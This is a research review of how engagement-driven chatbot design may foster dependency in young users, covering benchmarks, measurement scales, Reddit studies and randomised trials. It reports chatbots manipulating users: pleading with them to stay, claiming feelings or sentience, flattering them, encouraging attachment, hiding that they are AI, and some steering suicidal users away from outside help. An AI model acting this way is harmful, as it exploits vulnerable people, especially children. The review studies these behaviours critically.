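The study did not audit ChatGPT, Gemini or any other general-purpose product. The complaints in the interviews are about chatbots that kept asking questions, which is milder than pleading with users to stay. The one good reason to delay a goodbye is that the user has just mentioned suicide, in which case the chatbot should ask whether they are safe.

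### Claims of feeling or friendship

A chatbot can say that it cares, that it is proud of the user or that it will always be there. Such language makes the exchange feel like a relationship, and people are slower to abandon a relationship than a tool. *I am here for you*, a preregistered experiment, tested how this language appeals to young adolescents, using 284 pairs of American parents and children aged 11 to 15 recruited through an online research panel.

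Each participant read two conversations, in random order, between a chatbot and a pupil whose group had ignored their ideas for a school project. The researchers generated both with GPT-4.5 and matched them closely in length (175 and 179 words) and advice. Both encouraged the pupil to raise the matter with the group. In the relational version, the chatbot said "I care" and "I've got your back", and told the pupil that it was proud of them. In the transparent version, it said that AI doesn't experience feelings, and described what many students feel and what usually helps.

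The adolescents rated the relational chatbot as more human-like and more likable than the transparent one. On a five-point scale, they rated it higher for emotional closeness (3.62 against 2.83) and somewhat higher for trust (3.95 against 3.64), but they did not find it reliably more helpful. About two thirds of those who expressed a view preferred the relational style. That share excludes the 27 adolescents who wanted to talk to neither chatbot.

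Adolescents who preferred the relational style had poorer family relationships, according to their parents, than those who preferred the transparent style or liked both equally. They also had poorer peer relationships than those who liked both equally, and reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent style. Symptoms of depression did not differ. The evidence on social isolation was weak, and no two groups differed reliably.

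Relational language may appeal especially to vulnerable adolescents, according to the study. The differences between the groups are real, but those who preferred the relational style were close to average. On an anxiety scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, they averaged 51.3, while those who preferred the transparent style averaged 44.9, which is less anxious than average. Only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent style. On a similar scale for family relationships, the relational group averaged 46.6, a little below average but not a sign of obvious trouble, and the transparent group averaged 51.9.

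Participants also read a conversation rather than having one, and the experiment did not measure how long they would have talked. The transparent chatbot was rather stiff. It referred to itself as "AI" and cited research to an upset child, so some adolescents may have rejected its stiffness rather than its honesty. A third version that was warm, spoke naturally and said once that it had no feelings would have helped to separate these two explanations.

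In the logs of actual use that Moore and colleagues studied, conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. They continued more than 50% longer after the chatbot had implied that it was sentient. These are again correlations among people who reported harm. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, which confirms that general-purpose models make such claims.

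A chatbot can be supportive without claiming to be a friend, though a user may reasonably ask for a character with feelings, for example in a story. A kind tone can make it easier for a child to describe a problem. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of emotional companionship in Chinese and English, separates a warm manner from skills such as challenging someone or holding back a solution at the right time. Models built for role-play were the most immersive but ranked near the bottom.

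### Persistent memory

Chatbots with persistent memory use what a person said in earlier conversations. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations as well as saved facts about them. This can make users feel known. It also means they have less to explain each time, whereas they would have to start again if they switched to a competitor.

Memory can also supply reasons to talk. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes a research prototype called Day, for which Gemini 2.5 Pro read each person's earlier conversations and planned the next one. Gemini was instructed to look for enthusiasms and for "half-finished thoughts or casual mentions" worth following up. Claude then played Day and followed the plan. A chatbot built this way could ask a boy about a guitar he had mentioned in passing two weeks earlier. The prototype shows that the technique is available,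 but not that any general-purpose product uses it.

The main audits also don't measure how much memory prolongs use. Huang and colleagues, for example, sent each model a user's messages with no history from other conversations. Memory does have practical benefits. A chatbot is a better tutor if it remembers that a pupil has dyslexia or always confuses sine and cosine. Memory could also make a chatbot safer if it means that the chatbot takes a user's disclosure of self-harm into account in later conversations.

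### Notifications, unprompted messages and streaks

The features described so far depend on the user opening the app. A notification can bring a user back, and a message that appears to come from a friend may be harder to ignore than a news alert. General-purpose chatbots sometimes start conversations. ChatGPT has let users schedule reminders and recurring tasks since January 2025. That September, OpenAI introduced Pulse, initially for its highest-paying subscribers. Pulse prepares daily updates based partly on a user's past conversations.

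A daily vocabulary quiz that a pupil has asked for is different from an unrequested message saying that the chatbot has been thinking about her. Huang and colleagues make a similar distinction in their design code, written after consulting psychologists and trust-and-safety staff. They rule out surprise messages and push notifications unless an informed adult has explicitly asked for them, and they tell companies not to rely on excessive notifications or intermittent rewards. But their benchmark scores only the text of replies, so it does not show which products break these rules.

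A streak counts the days in a row on which someone has used an app, and returns to zero after a missed day. Snapchat made streaks familiar to teenagers by counting the days on which two friends exchange pictures. After 200 days, someone may open the app just to keep the streak. Replika has similarly given users points and virtual currency for chatting. None of the audits discussed here reports streaks in a general-purpose chatbot, but none looked for them. A streak can help someone keep up a useful habit such as practising French. The risk is greater when users are rewarded simply for talking to the chatbot, because they then gain nothing by finishing sooner.

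### How current general-purpose models compare

Researchers have tested general-purpose models for these behaviours since at least March 2025, when *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) included "user retention" among six kinds of dark pattern. That August, *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) found that four models, including Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, encouraged companionship much more often than they set boundaries.

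Newer models vary widely in how often they show unwanted behaviours. The table gives results from Huang and colleagues for the four newest models in their test, all released in September 2026, and for GPT-4o. Each figure is the share of checks in which a model showed an unwanted behaviour, so lower is better. A longer conversation counts as showing the behaviour if any reply does.

| Model | Opening replies | Longer conversations |
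|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.6% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 37.5% |

Grok 4.7 had the best result of all 26 models, only 19 months after Grok 3 had the worst, at 67.3%. Grok 4.7 also had the lowest rates of flattery and engagement hooks, even though Elon Musk reportedly pressed xAI's staff to increase the time people spend with Grok. The opening messages had been public since May 2026, so a company could have trained on them, but the four new models ranked in the same order in the longer conversations, which were not public.

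The totals cover more than engagement, since one of the nine behaviours is a model failing to say it is an AI when a user seems to take it for a person. Even Grok 4.7 did this in 53% of the relevant checks. The researchers tested the models without the system prompt a consumer app would add, so the apps may behave better or worse.

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond to a user who grows steadily more attached. Claude Sonnet 4 played four adults, including a recently widowed retiree, who began with ordinary requests. Except in control conversations, they then treated the chatbot as a person, a loved one or a replacement for other people, over up to 12 turns. A judge scored each reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the attachment). In one conversation, Grok 4.1 Fast told the user to "come to me first" because it was always there and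 needed no appointment.

Averaged over 100 conversations with each model, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.14 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.26. GPT-5 and its smaller version scored about 0.4, the two Gemini models about 0.8, and the two Grok models 0.82 and 0.99. A second judge ranked the models in almost the same order, but its highest score was only 2.4 times its lowest, compared with 7.1 times for the first judge. The order is therefore more reliable than the size of the gaps. The models tested were those available free in April 2026, so Grok's poor result does not contradict its later success. Models from the same company scored similarly whatever their size, which suggests that companies' training choices matter more than size.

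Neither benchmark tests how a model treats a child. Singh and colleagues considered including a character under 18 but decided against it, because the right reply may differ for minors and adults. Huang and colleagues used a collection that leaves out conversations identified as coming from minors.

A third test concerns users in crisis, when continuing the conversation may be the right response. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) reports on 2,550 simulated conversations in which a user mentioned suicidal thoughts and repeatedly refused outside help. All but the three chatbots that most persistently recommended such help offered to keep talking in at least 82.5% of their replies to these refusals. The sooner a chatbot stopped recommending outside help, the more likely it was to present itself as a source of support.

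Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through nearly all of the ten refusals, but once the user had changed the subject, it asked about their safety in only 0.7% of its replies. GPT-5.6 Luna recommended help almost as persistently and still asked about safety in 90.7% of its replies after the change of subject. The four Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply to a refusal but rarely recommended outside help, so they would have given a user in danger little encouragement to speak to anyone else.

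## What chatbot dependency is and how it is measured

A chatbot can flatter a child and prolong their conversations every night without making the child dependent on it. Dependency is about what happens in the user's life, so researchers have to measure it separately from benchmarks, which score what the chatbot writes, and they do not yet agree on what to look for.

A 15-year-old who uses ChatGPT for three hours a day is a heavy user, whether or not the use is good for her. If she opens it without thinking whenever she sits down to do homework, she has a habit. If it feels like a friend and she would miss it, she is emotionally attached to it. Mild attachment seems fairly common. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* cites the Internet Matters survey, in which 35% of British children aged 9 to 17 said that chatting with a chatbot felt like talking to a friend. The figure was 50% among children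 with special educational needs or a health condition that required professional help.

A child's chatbot use amounts to dependency only if she finds it hard to cut down and the use harms her. *Addiction* usually means a more severe and persistent condition, in which she has lost control of her use and continues despite the harm.

Researchers distinguish problematic use, dependence and addiction in different ways. The psychiatric review *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) describes a pyramid with problematic use at the bottom, dependence in the middle and addiction at the top. Problematic use involves distress or impaired functioning. Dependence is meant to include problematic use, but Vasiliu also writes that a dependent person need not have lost control or be clearly impaired. By that looser definition, a student who uses Claude all day and would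 hate to lose it is dependent even if they are doing well.

*The adaptive ecological trap*, a study of middle-school pupils, uses a stricter definition. Pupils are dependent if they turn to AI first for help, have difficulty moderating that use, and suffer at school, in relationships or emotionally because of it. The researchers also asked teachers to nominate pupils who showed signs of dependency, such as protesting when they could not use AI. Most research in this field relies entirely on users' self-reports.

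### The components of behavioural addiction

Psychologists apply the idea of addiction to some activities as well as to drugs. Much of the research on chatbot dependency uses psychologist Mark Griffiths's six-component model of addiction. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) applied the model to teenagers' posts about the companion app Character.AI. The examples below paraphrase some of those posts.

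| Component | Meaning | What a teenager described |
|---|---|---|
| Salience, or preoccupation | The activity dominates a person's thoughts | Thinking all day about a character the user regarded as a girlfriend |
| Mood modification | The person uses the activity to change how they feel | Asking characters for comfort and encouragement in order to feel good |
| Tolerance | The person needs more to get the same effect | Occasional use that became daily as the user grew depressed |
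| Withdrawal | Stopping brings distress | Anxiety whenever the user was offline |
| Conflict | The activity interferes with the rest of life | Skipping classes to use the app |
| Relapse | Attempts to stop fail | Deleting the app many times and reinstalling it when feeling low |

Some of these are much stronger signs of trouble than others. Using a chatbot to change one's mood is a weak sign, because plenty of people listen to music for the same reason. Growing use is also weak evidence of tolerance, because people use a product more as they find new things to do with it. Skipping classes and repeatedly failing to stop are harder to explain as ordinary use.

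Neither of the main diagnostic manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, includes a chatbot disorder. Both recognise gambling disorder. ICD-11 also recognises gaming disorder, which has three core features: impaired control, a growing priority over other interests and daily activities, and continuation despite negative consequences. These features typically persist for 12 months. DSM-5-TR lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study, and its proposed diagnosis requires a person to meet at least five of nine criteria within a year. A doctor can still diagnose a recognised condition, such as depression, in a teenager who uses a chatbot heavily.

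### How the scales work, and what they can mistake

Vasiliu counts at least seven questionnaires that measure problematic chatbot use. Respondents usually rate their agreement with a series of statements, and the researcher adds up the ratings. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, developed with 1,040 Taiwanese adults, has 11 statements rated from 1 to 4, so totals run from 11 to 44.

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026), a study of young adults' views of AI dependence, used statements from several such scales, including "I rely too much on AI chatbots" and "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots". Another statement was about becoming "fully absorbed" when using a chatbot.

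Suppose two pupils rate three statements about their chatbot use, taken from two different scales, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). A boy who is building a game with Claude's help gives 4 for absorption, 3 for unease (his project is due next week) and 2 for relying on it too much. A girl who talks to ChatGPT until three in the morning and has begun to miss school gives 3 to each. Both score 9 out of 12, although only the girl is in trouble. A full scale may also include statements about harm, but high scores for absorption and need can still make up for low scores for harm in a single total.

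Scales adapted from research on drugs or gaming are especially likely to misclassify ordinary reliance as dependency. Feeling uneasy when a drug is unavailable is a warning sign, but people also feel uneasy without their glasses. Gaming usually takes time away from homework, whereas a child may be using a chatbot for homework.

Research on social media has the same difficulty. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026), which used data from an international survey of schoolchildren, notes that the leading questionnaires take their criteria from substance use disorders. Researchers combine the answers into one score, which they use to separate pathological from recreational users and to estimate how many young people have a problem. According to the study's title, a high score does not necessarily indicate problematic behaviour.

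A scale can also be internally consistent when its scores are only weakly related to distress. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* tested a Spanish version of one chatbot scale. Students who agreed with one of its statements tended to agree with the others. But higher scores had no significant association with depressive symptoms and only a small one with anxiety, which was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for social and academic differences. Dependence on chatbots may have little to do with anxiety or depression among these students, or the scale may mostly measure ordinary reliance.

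Milton and colleagues found a mismatch in the other direction. They questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general-purpose chatbots at least once a week, recruited through a newsletter for interns and Prolific, a website for finding research participants. The 74 who said they felt dependent tended to disagree with the statements in the dependence scales. Their median ratings were 2 out of 4 for relying too much on chatbots and 1 out of 5 for being emotionally dependent.

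They mainly used "dependence" to mean using a chatbot constantly, for everything, and handing over work they used to do themselves. One relied on AI completely to pass a maths class. Another was getting better grades but learning less, and a programmer felt their coding skills were fading. Several had begun to doubt their own abilities. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for purposes related to companionship.

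Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales need to change because they do not measure lost skills and confidence. This criticism is fair, since learning less harms a student. But asking people whether they are dependent is also a flawed measure. Many participants who called themselves dependent did not think they relied on chatbots too much, so some were probably describing a habit.

Session length may not be a good warning sign of dependency. In the same study, the dependent group typically used chatbots several times a day and the others several times a week, but their sessions did not clearly differ in length. The researchers counted only large differences, so a smaller one may exist.

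### Young users' own accounts

Many of the most detailed descriptions of dependency come from Reddit, where people post in discussion forums under pseudonyms. For the Character.AI study, Namvarpour and colleagues searched the app's largest forum for posts from January 2023 to April 2025 containing terms such as "addict", "obsess" and "unhealthy". Removing duplicates and deleted posts left 5,535. They used a language model to pick out posts that appeared to come from someone aged 13 to 17, then checked its selection by hand. One researcher coded the remaining 318 posts, from 291 accounts, for the six components of addiction.

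The most common sign was frustration at being unable to stop, which appeared in 60 posts (19%). Another 43 posts (14%) described attachment to a character, and 40 (13%) described putting the app before everything else. Only 15 described a relapse, and only 5 described a need for more time or deeper involvement. These shares look low for posts found by searching for words like "addict", which may be because nobody asked the posters about each sign. A girl who writes about her lost sleep, for example, may not mention that she has deleted the app twice.

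Some of the coding also seems generous. The researchers found 33 instances of withdrawal, of which 22 were complaints about changes to the site. One user was crying and afraid to sleep in case a character disappeared overnight, which resembles withdrawal, but being annoyed that a product has got worse does not.

The posts also suggest some reasons why teenagers start and stop using the app. The most common reason for using it was coping with stress or distress, which appeared in 39 posts, compared with 18 that mentioned creativity or entertainment. Another 18 described using it less after making friends, starting a relationship or finding other priorities.

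In September 2026, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi published a much larger study, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*. They started with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities, covering ChatGPT and Replika as well as Character.AI. They narrowed these down with a scoring system that favoured, for example, posts combining attachment with distress. They then used a language model to identify users who were probably teenagers, based on clues such as mentions of parents or exams. The model did well in a check on 1,000 posts, but nobody verified the users' real ages. The researchers sorted the final 17,053 quotations, drawn from 3,930 posts, into 53 topics and seven broad themes.

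The largest theme, with 1,730 posts, covered guilt, stigma, trouble with schoolwork and loss of control. One user kept choosing the chatbot over revising for upcoming exams. The next largest theme, with 1,553 posts, was the comfort of always having something to talk to. A post could count towards several themes. Some experiences were good. One user practised romantic conversations on Character.AI and then found the courage to tell a crush. Another user, however, felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. This user already knew that the chatbot wasn't real, so reminding such users that they are talking to a machine would give them no new information.

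Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, studied users of any age. From 14 Reddit communities they collected 334 posts and comments by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. They proposed three types:

- **Escapist roleplay** (125 entries) means becoming absorbed in fictional worlds, often to the point of preferring them to real life.
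- **Pseudosocial companion** (86 entries) means becoming attached to a chatbot as if it were a friend, relative or partner.
- **Epistemic rabbit hole** (13 entries) means compulsively asking one question after another. One such user noticed headaches and brain fog.

The other entries had no clear type. Of the 197 entries that mentioned any symptom, 55% described preoccupation, 32% conflict with the rest of life, 23% relapse and 19% withdrawal.

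Of the three types, the rabbit hole is closest to ordinary use of a general-purpose chatbot, but the evidence for it comes from only 13 entries. The other two types are not confined to companion apps, because people also use ChatGPT for roleplay and companionship. Still, the accounts provide much more evidence about the use of fictional characters than about cases like a pupil who cannot stop asking ChatGPT about chemistry.

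The distinction may affect what helps people stop. In 18 of 19 entries about hobbies or other creative outlets, people absorbed in roleplay reported that these helped. Making real connections helped all four people with companion-type attachments who tried it, but none of the three role-players who did. Simply cutting down or quitting had mixed results, with people describing it as helpful in 13 entries and unhelpful in 15. These numbers are very small, but they fit the common-sense idea that a substitute has to provide what the chatbot did.

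All three Reddit studies are good evidence that some people, including some who appear to be teenagers, feel unable to stop using chatbots and believe that chatbots are damaging their lives. They also provide details, such as guilt towards a character, that a questionnaire borrowed from gaming would miss. They cannot show how common these experiences are, because the researchers looked for people with a problem. A boy who chats to a character for half an hour before bed has little reason to post about it. Dividing 291 accounts by the forum's 2.5 million members would not give a rate either, since many teenagers never state their age and many never post.

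The posts also cannot establish cause and effect. A teenager who is already lonely and sleeping badly may turn to a chatbot at night and then reasonably blame it for the lost sleep.

### How common dependency is among minors

There is no known estimate of chatbot dependency from a nationally representative sample of minors. The representative surveys measured other things. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, for example, surveyed Americans aged 12 to 21 from randomly recruited panels about whether they had sought advice from AI when sad, angry or nervous. Pew asked how often teenagers used chatbots, and Common Sense Media asked how hard a month without AI would be.

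Vasiliu cites a study of Chinese adolescents, with an average age of 13, in which 17% of 5,057 participants counted as dependent on AI. A semester later, 24% of 3,843 did. The study measured dependence on AI technologies in general, and the results depend on where the researchers set the cut-off on their scale, so these figures are not the share of teenagers addicted to chatbots. The second round had about a quarter fewer participants, so part of the rise may reflect who stayed in the study.

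Other figures are also hard to apply to minors. A survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe classed 33% as having addictive patterns of use. Vasiliu attributes the variation between studies to differences in measures, culture and study design.

Current evidence does not show whether the dependency rate among pupils who use chatbots is closer to 1% or 17%. In a school with 640 such pupils, a rate of 1% would mean about six dependent pupils, whom a counsellor could see one by one, but a rate of 17% would mean about 109, and the school would need a different sort of plan.

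### The dispute over the word "addiction"

*People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) makes the main scholarly case against the term, questioning whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a valid concept. According to Shen and colleagues, its central objection is that researchers have too little evidence of negative consequences or impaired functioning. Without such evidence, a scale may classify enthusiasm for a new tool as a disorder.

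*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), a report from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, also makes a political case. It presents fears of chatbot addiction as part of a series of similar fears about television, video games and social media. It rejects comparisons with alcohol and tobacco, arguing that every brand of those products harms children because it contains the same dangerous chemicals, whereas chatbots differ from one another.

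This is a good reason not to treat every chatbot like a cigarette, but it does little to rule out addiction. Both diagnostic manuals recognise gambling disorder, even though a slot machine contains no dangerous chemical. Some psychiatrists overstate the danger. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) compares the chatbot business to a drug pusher handing out free samples in a schoolyard, but the scales and the Reddit posts don't show that chatbots have anything like that effect on most children.

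Shen and colleagues reply to critics that people in their study did report damage to their work, studies and relationships, and that leaving real problems unrecognised is also harmful. Their evidence comes only from what self-selected people wrote, but it contradicts the claim that nobody reports harm. Vasiliu describes such harm in a clinical case without using the word "addiction". A 50-year-old man with a history of depression used ChatGPT to create five virtual lovers, all based on an idol he admired. He spent only about two hours a day with them, yet his sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he kept using the chatbot but replaced the lovers with two caring sister figures and excluded romance, and he gradually improved over the next ten days. One case cannot establish a treatment, but the man needed help even though no diagnostic manual named his condition.

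The two sides disagree more about the word "addiction" than about the harm. ITIF itself warns that a chatbot that unlocks rewards after a certain amount of conversation may encourage children to put chatting before sleep. A company can remove such a reward, and a parent can act on the lost sleep, without deciding whether the child is addicted. The label may even make it harder to help. Eighteen posts in the Character.AI study expressed shame, and some teenagers hid how much they used the app because they expected others to judge them.

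A diagnosis would matter more for treatment, because a doctor needs to know whether the chatbot use is the problem or a response to another one. Vasiliu notes that problematic internet use can be a by-product of depression, anxiety or trauma. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) suggests that problematic chatbot use may both result from such difficulties and make them worse. Most of the studies it reviewed questioned people only once, so telling these possibilities apart requires trials and studies that follow the same young people over time.

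## Whether engagement-driven design causes dependency in young users

Critics accuse chatbot companies of making children dependent by pursuing engagement. This accusation combines several claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Claim | What would establish it |
|---|---|
| Companies select for engagement | Their own accounts of how they train chatbots and choose between versions |
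| Selection changes the chatbot's behaviour | A comparison of replies before and after selection, with everything else kept the same |
| The behaviour increases use | A trial that randomly gives people a chatbot with or without the behaviour and records how much they use it |
| More use causes dependency or harm | A trial that randomly changes how much people use a chatbot, then follows their sleep, schoolwork, relationships and ability to cut down |
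| This happens to minors | The same trials with minors |

Company publications and the GPT-4o episode provide good evidence for the first two claims. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) also found a broader trend in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for behaviour that seeks a relationship with the user, such as simulated emotion or stories about the chatbot's own life. Scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Selection for engagement would produce this trend, though companies may have had other reasons for making chatbots friendlier. The effects on people are much harder to establish.

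### Reverse causation

Most findings on young people come from surveys that question them once, and such surveys can link chatbot use to loneliness even if chatbots make no one lonelier. For example, a school might have 100 lonely pupils and 100 who are not lonely, and a chatbot that has no effect on loneliness. Lonely pupils have more reason to try it, so 40 of them might use it, compared with 20 of the others. A survey would then find that 67% of users are lonely, compared with 43% of non-users. This difference would be a case of reverse causation, because loneliness led pupils to use the chatbot.

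A real survey has the same difficulty. According to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*, clinical-level emotional difficulties were 26% more common among students who used AI for emotional support, after adjusting for loneliness, demographics and academic use of AI. But the researchers could adjust only for what they had measured. A student whose parents are separating, for example, may both feel worse and talk to a chatbot more. The university reasonably presents such use as a possible sign of distress. The experiment on relational language also fits this explanation, since the adolescents who preferred the warmer chatbot were more stressed even though they had only read a conversation with it.

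Following the same people over time helps show whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or the reverse. If loneliness in September predicts chatbot use in January, but chatbot use in September does not predict loneliness in January, then loneliness probably came first. A randomised trial provides better evidence. When chance decides who gets which chatbot, or who has to stop using one, the groups are about equally lonely at the start, so a later difference between them is unlikely to come from existing loneliness.

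### Whether design increases use

Randomised tests show that design can increase the use of companion chatbots. Chai's reward model raised retention, and adults talked for longer when chatbots replied manipulatively to their goodbyes.

There is some evidence for general-purpose chatbots too. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 adults to different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. Participants averaged 6.2 minutes a day with an emotionally expressive voice, 5.6 with a neutral voice and 4.4 when typing, so much of the increase probably came from speaking instead of typing.

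People are also drawn to sycophantic chatbots. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 adults talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. Of these participants, 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the one that agreed, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

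However, users' first impressions may overstate a chatbot's lasting appeal. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking chatbots were 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale after the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging after the twentieth. A company that relies on quick comparisons could therefore choose a level of warmth that users later tire of. None of these trials tested whether a closing question or an unrequested compliment brings people back to ChatGPT the next day.

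### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In an often-cited study, Fang and colleagues asked participants, whose average age was 40, to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for a month. Those who spent more time on it were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and scored higher for emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers allowed for their starting scores.

But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so the finding could reflect reverse causation. Someone having a bad month may have talked for longer because of it. Every participant also used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one. Average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the season or the holidays could explain this.

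The randomised comparisons were less alarming. People given the expressive voice talked longest, but once the researchers adjusted for time spent, they scored lower on emotional dependence and problematic use than people who typed. That advantage disappeared at higher levels of use. The adjusted result is hard to interpret because the voice itself affected how long people talked, but it is a reason not to assume that whatever increases use also increases dependency.

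The trial provided little evidence about severe cases, because nobody averaged more than 28 minutes a day and emotional dependence after the first week averaged only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Older participants were slightly more likely to end up dependent, which would be surprising if youth were the main risk. However, differences between 30-year-olds and 50-year-olds may not apply to 14-year-olds.

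### A chatbot made to seek a relationship

Kirk and colleagues provide the best evidence that a chatbot's behaviour can make people attached to it. They worked with Llama-3.1-70B, a general-purpose model, and identified a direction in its internal calculations that corresponded to relationship-seeking replies. They could then adjust the behaviour like a volume control:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal representation of the conversation, $v$ is the relationship-seeking direction and $h'$ is the altered representation from which the model writes its reply. A positive $\lambda$ makes the chatbot warmer and more personal, a negative $\lambda$ makes it colder and more formal, and a $\lambda$ of zero leaves its behavior unchanged.

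The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to chatbots with one of five settings, from −1 (relationship-avoiding) to +1 (relationship-seeking), for four weeks of short conversations every weekday. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the chatbot could use earlier conversations. On scales of 0 to 100, people with relationship-seeking versions scored 6 points higher than those with relationship-avoiding versions on how sad they felt when conversations ended, 10 points higher on how well understood they felt, and 6 points higher on how inclined they were to seek AI companionship in future. Access to earlier conversations made little difference.

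Attachment was strongest at a setting of about 0.5, and the most effusive version put people off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 would be at about 0.3, which is close to the peak.

Over the month, 23% of participants became sadder about the conversations ending while liking the chatbot less. Kirk and colleagues treat this combination as a sign that dependency is forming. They estimate that it would appear in one extra person for every 23 given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or one for every 11 if the conversations were also personal. They tested only for an increase, which is an easier test to pass than the usual one for a change in either direction.

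Feeling sad when a daily conversation ends is much less serious than missing school. The relationship-seeking versions had no measurable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, though this may be because talking about politics helped.

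Everyone in the trial had roughly the same schedule of conversations, so the warmer chatbots increased attachment without first increasing use. This complicates the charge that companies cause dependency through engagement-driven design. It also means that limiting a child's time with a chatbot might do little to reduce this effect.

### Sycophancy and satisfaction with other people

The studies by Ibrahim and colleagues involved 3,075 adults in all, but the finding on human contact comes from only one study, which randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it in 12 sessions over three weeks.

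People who used the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral version. The difference is small, and the comparison was planned as exploratory rather than as a main test. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people but differed in how the chatbot compared with those people. The sycophantic version made users feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did.

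The conversations were about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because agreement is most likely to do damage there. Everyday chats about homework would probably have less effect. However, the chatbot did not remember earlier conversations, and a real product that does might seem more understanding. People with few social ties were not more strongly affected on the study's main measures, which is some evidence against the idea that sycophancy mostly affects isolated people.

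In an earlier experiment, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 adults talked to a version of GPT-4o that either justified or condemned their conduct. That comparison had no neutral version, so it is hard to know how much of any difference came from the flattery and how much from the criticism. Despite the paper's title, the experiment cannot reveal dependency, because the session lasted only 20 minutes.

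### What happened when people stopped

Taking a chatbot away from people who already use it is a more direct test of whether use does harm. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked 36 services in participants' browsers.

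Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The group also saw more people face to face, and was still less lonely two weeks after the ban ended. Emotional state and general wellbeing did not measurably change.

These people had mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some said that during the ban they had asked relatives or colleagues for help instead. The same could happen at school, where a pupil who asks ChatGPT about fractions has one less reason to talk to a classmate. If so, a chatbot can make a child a little lonelier just by being useful, even if it doesn't flatter her or pretend to be her friend.

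The trial has some weaknesses. The final survey was completed by 86% of the two-week group and 74% of the other group, so the people who remained in each may have differed. Participants also knew how long they had given up AI, which may have affected how they described their social lives. If each extra hour of daily use did more damage, heavier daily users should have benefited more than lighter ones. They did not, although people who had used ChatGPT for longer overall did benefit more.

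The study provides even less evidence about dependency, because it left out anyone unwilling to give up AI in exchange for $40 a week.

### Studies lasting a year

Longer studies cover more realistic periods but don't randomise chatbot use. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, greater social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory and urge caution.

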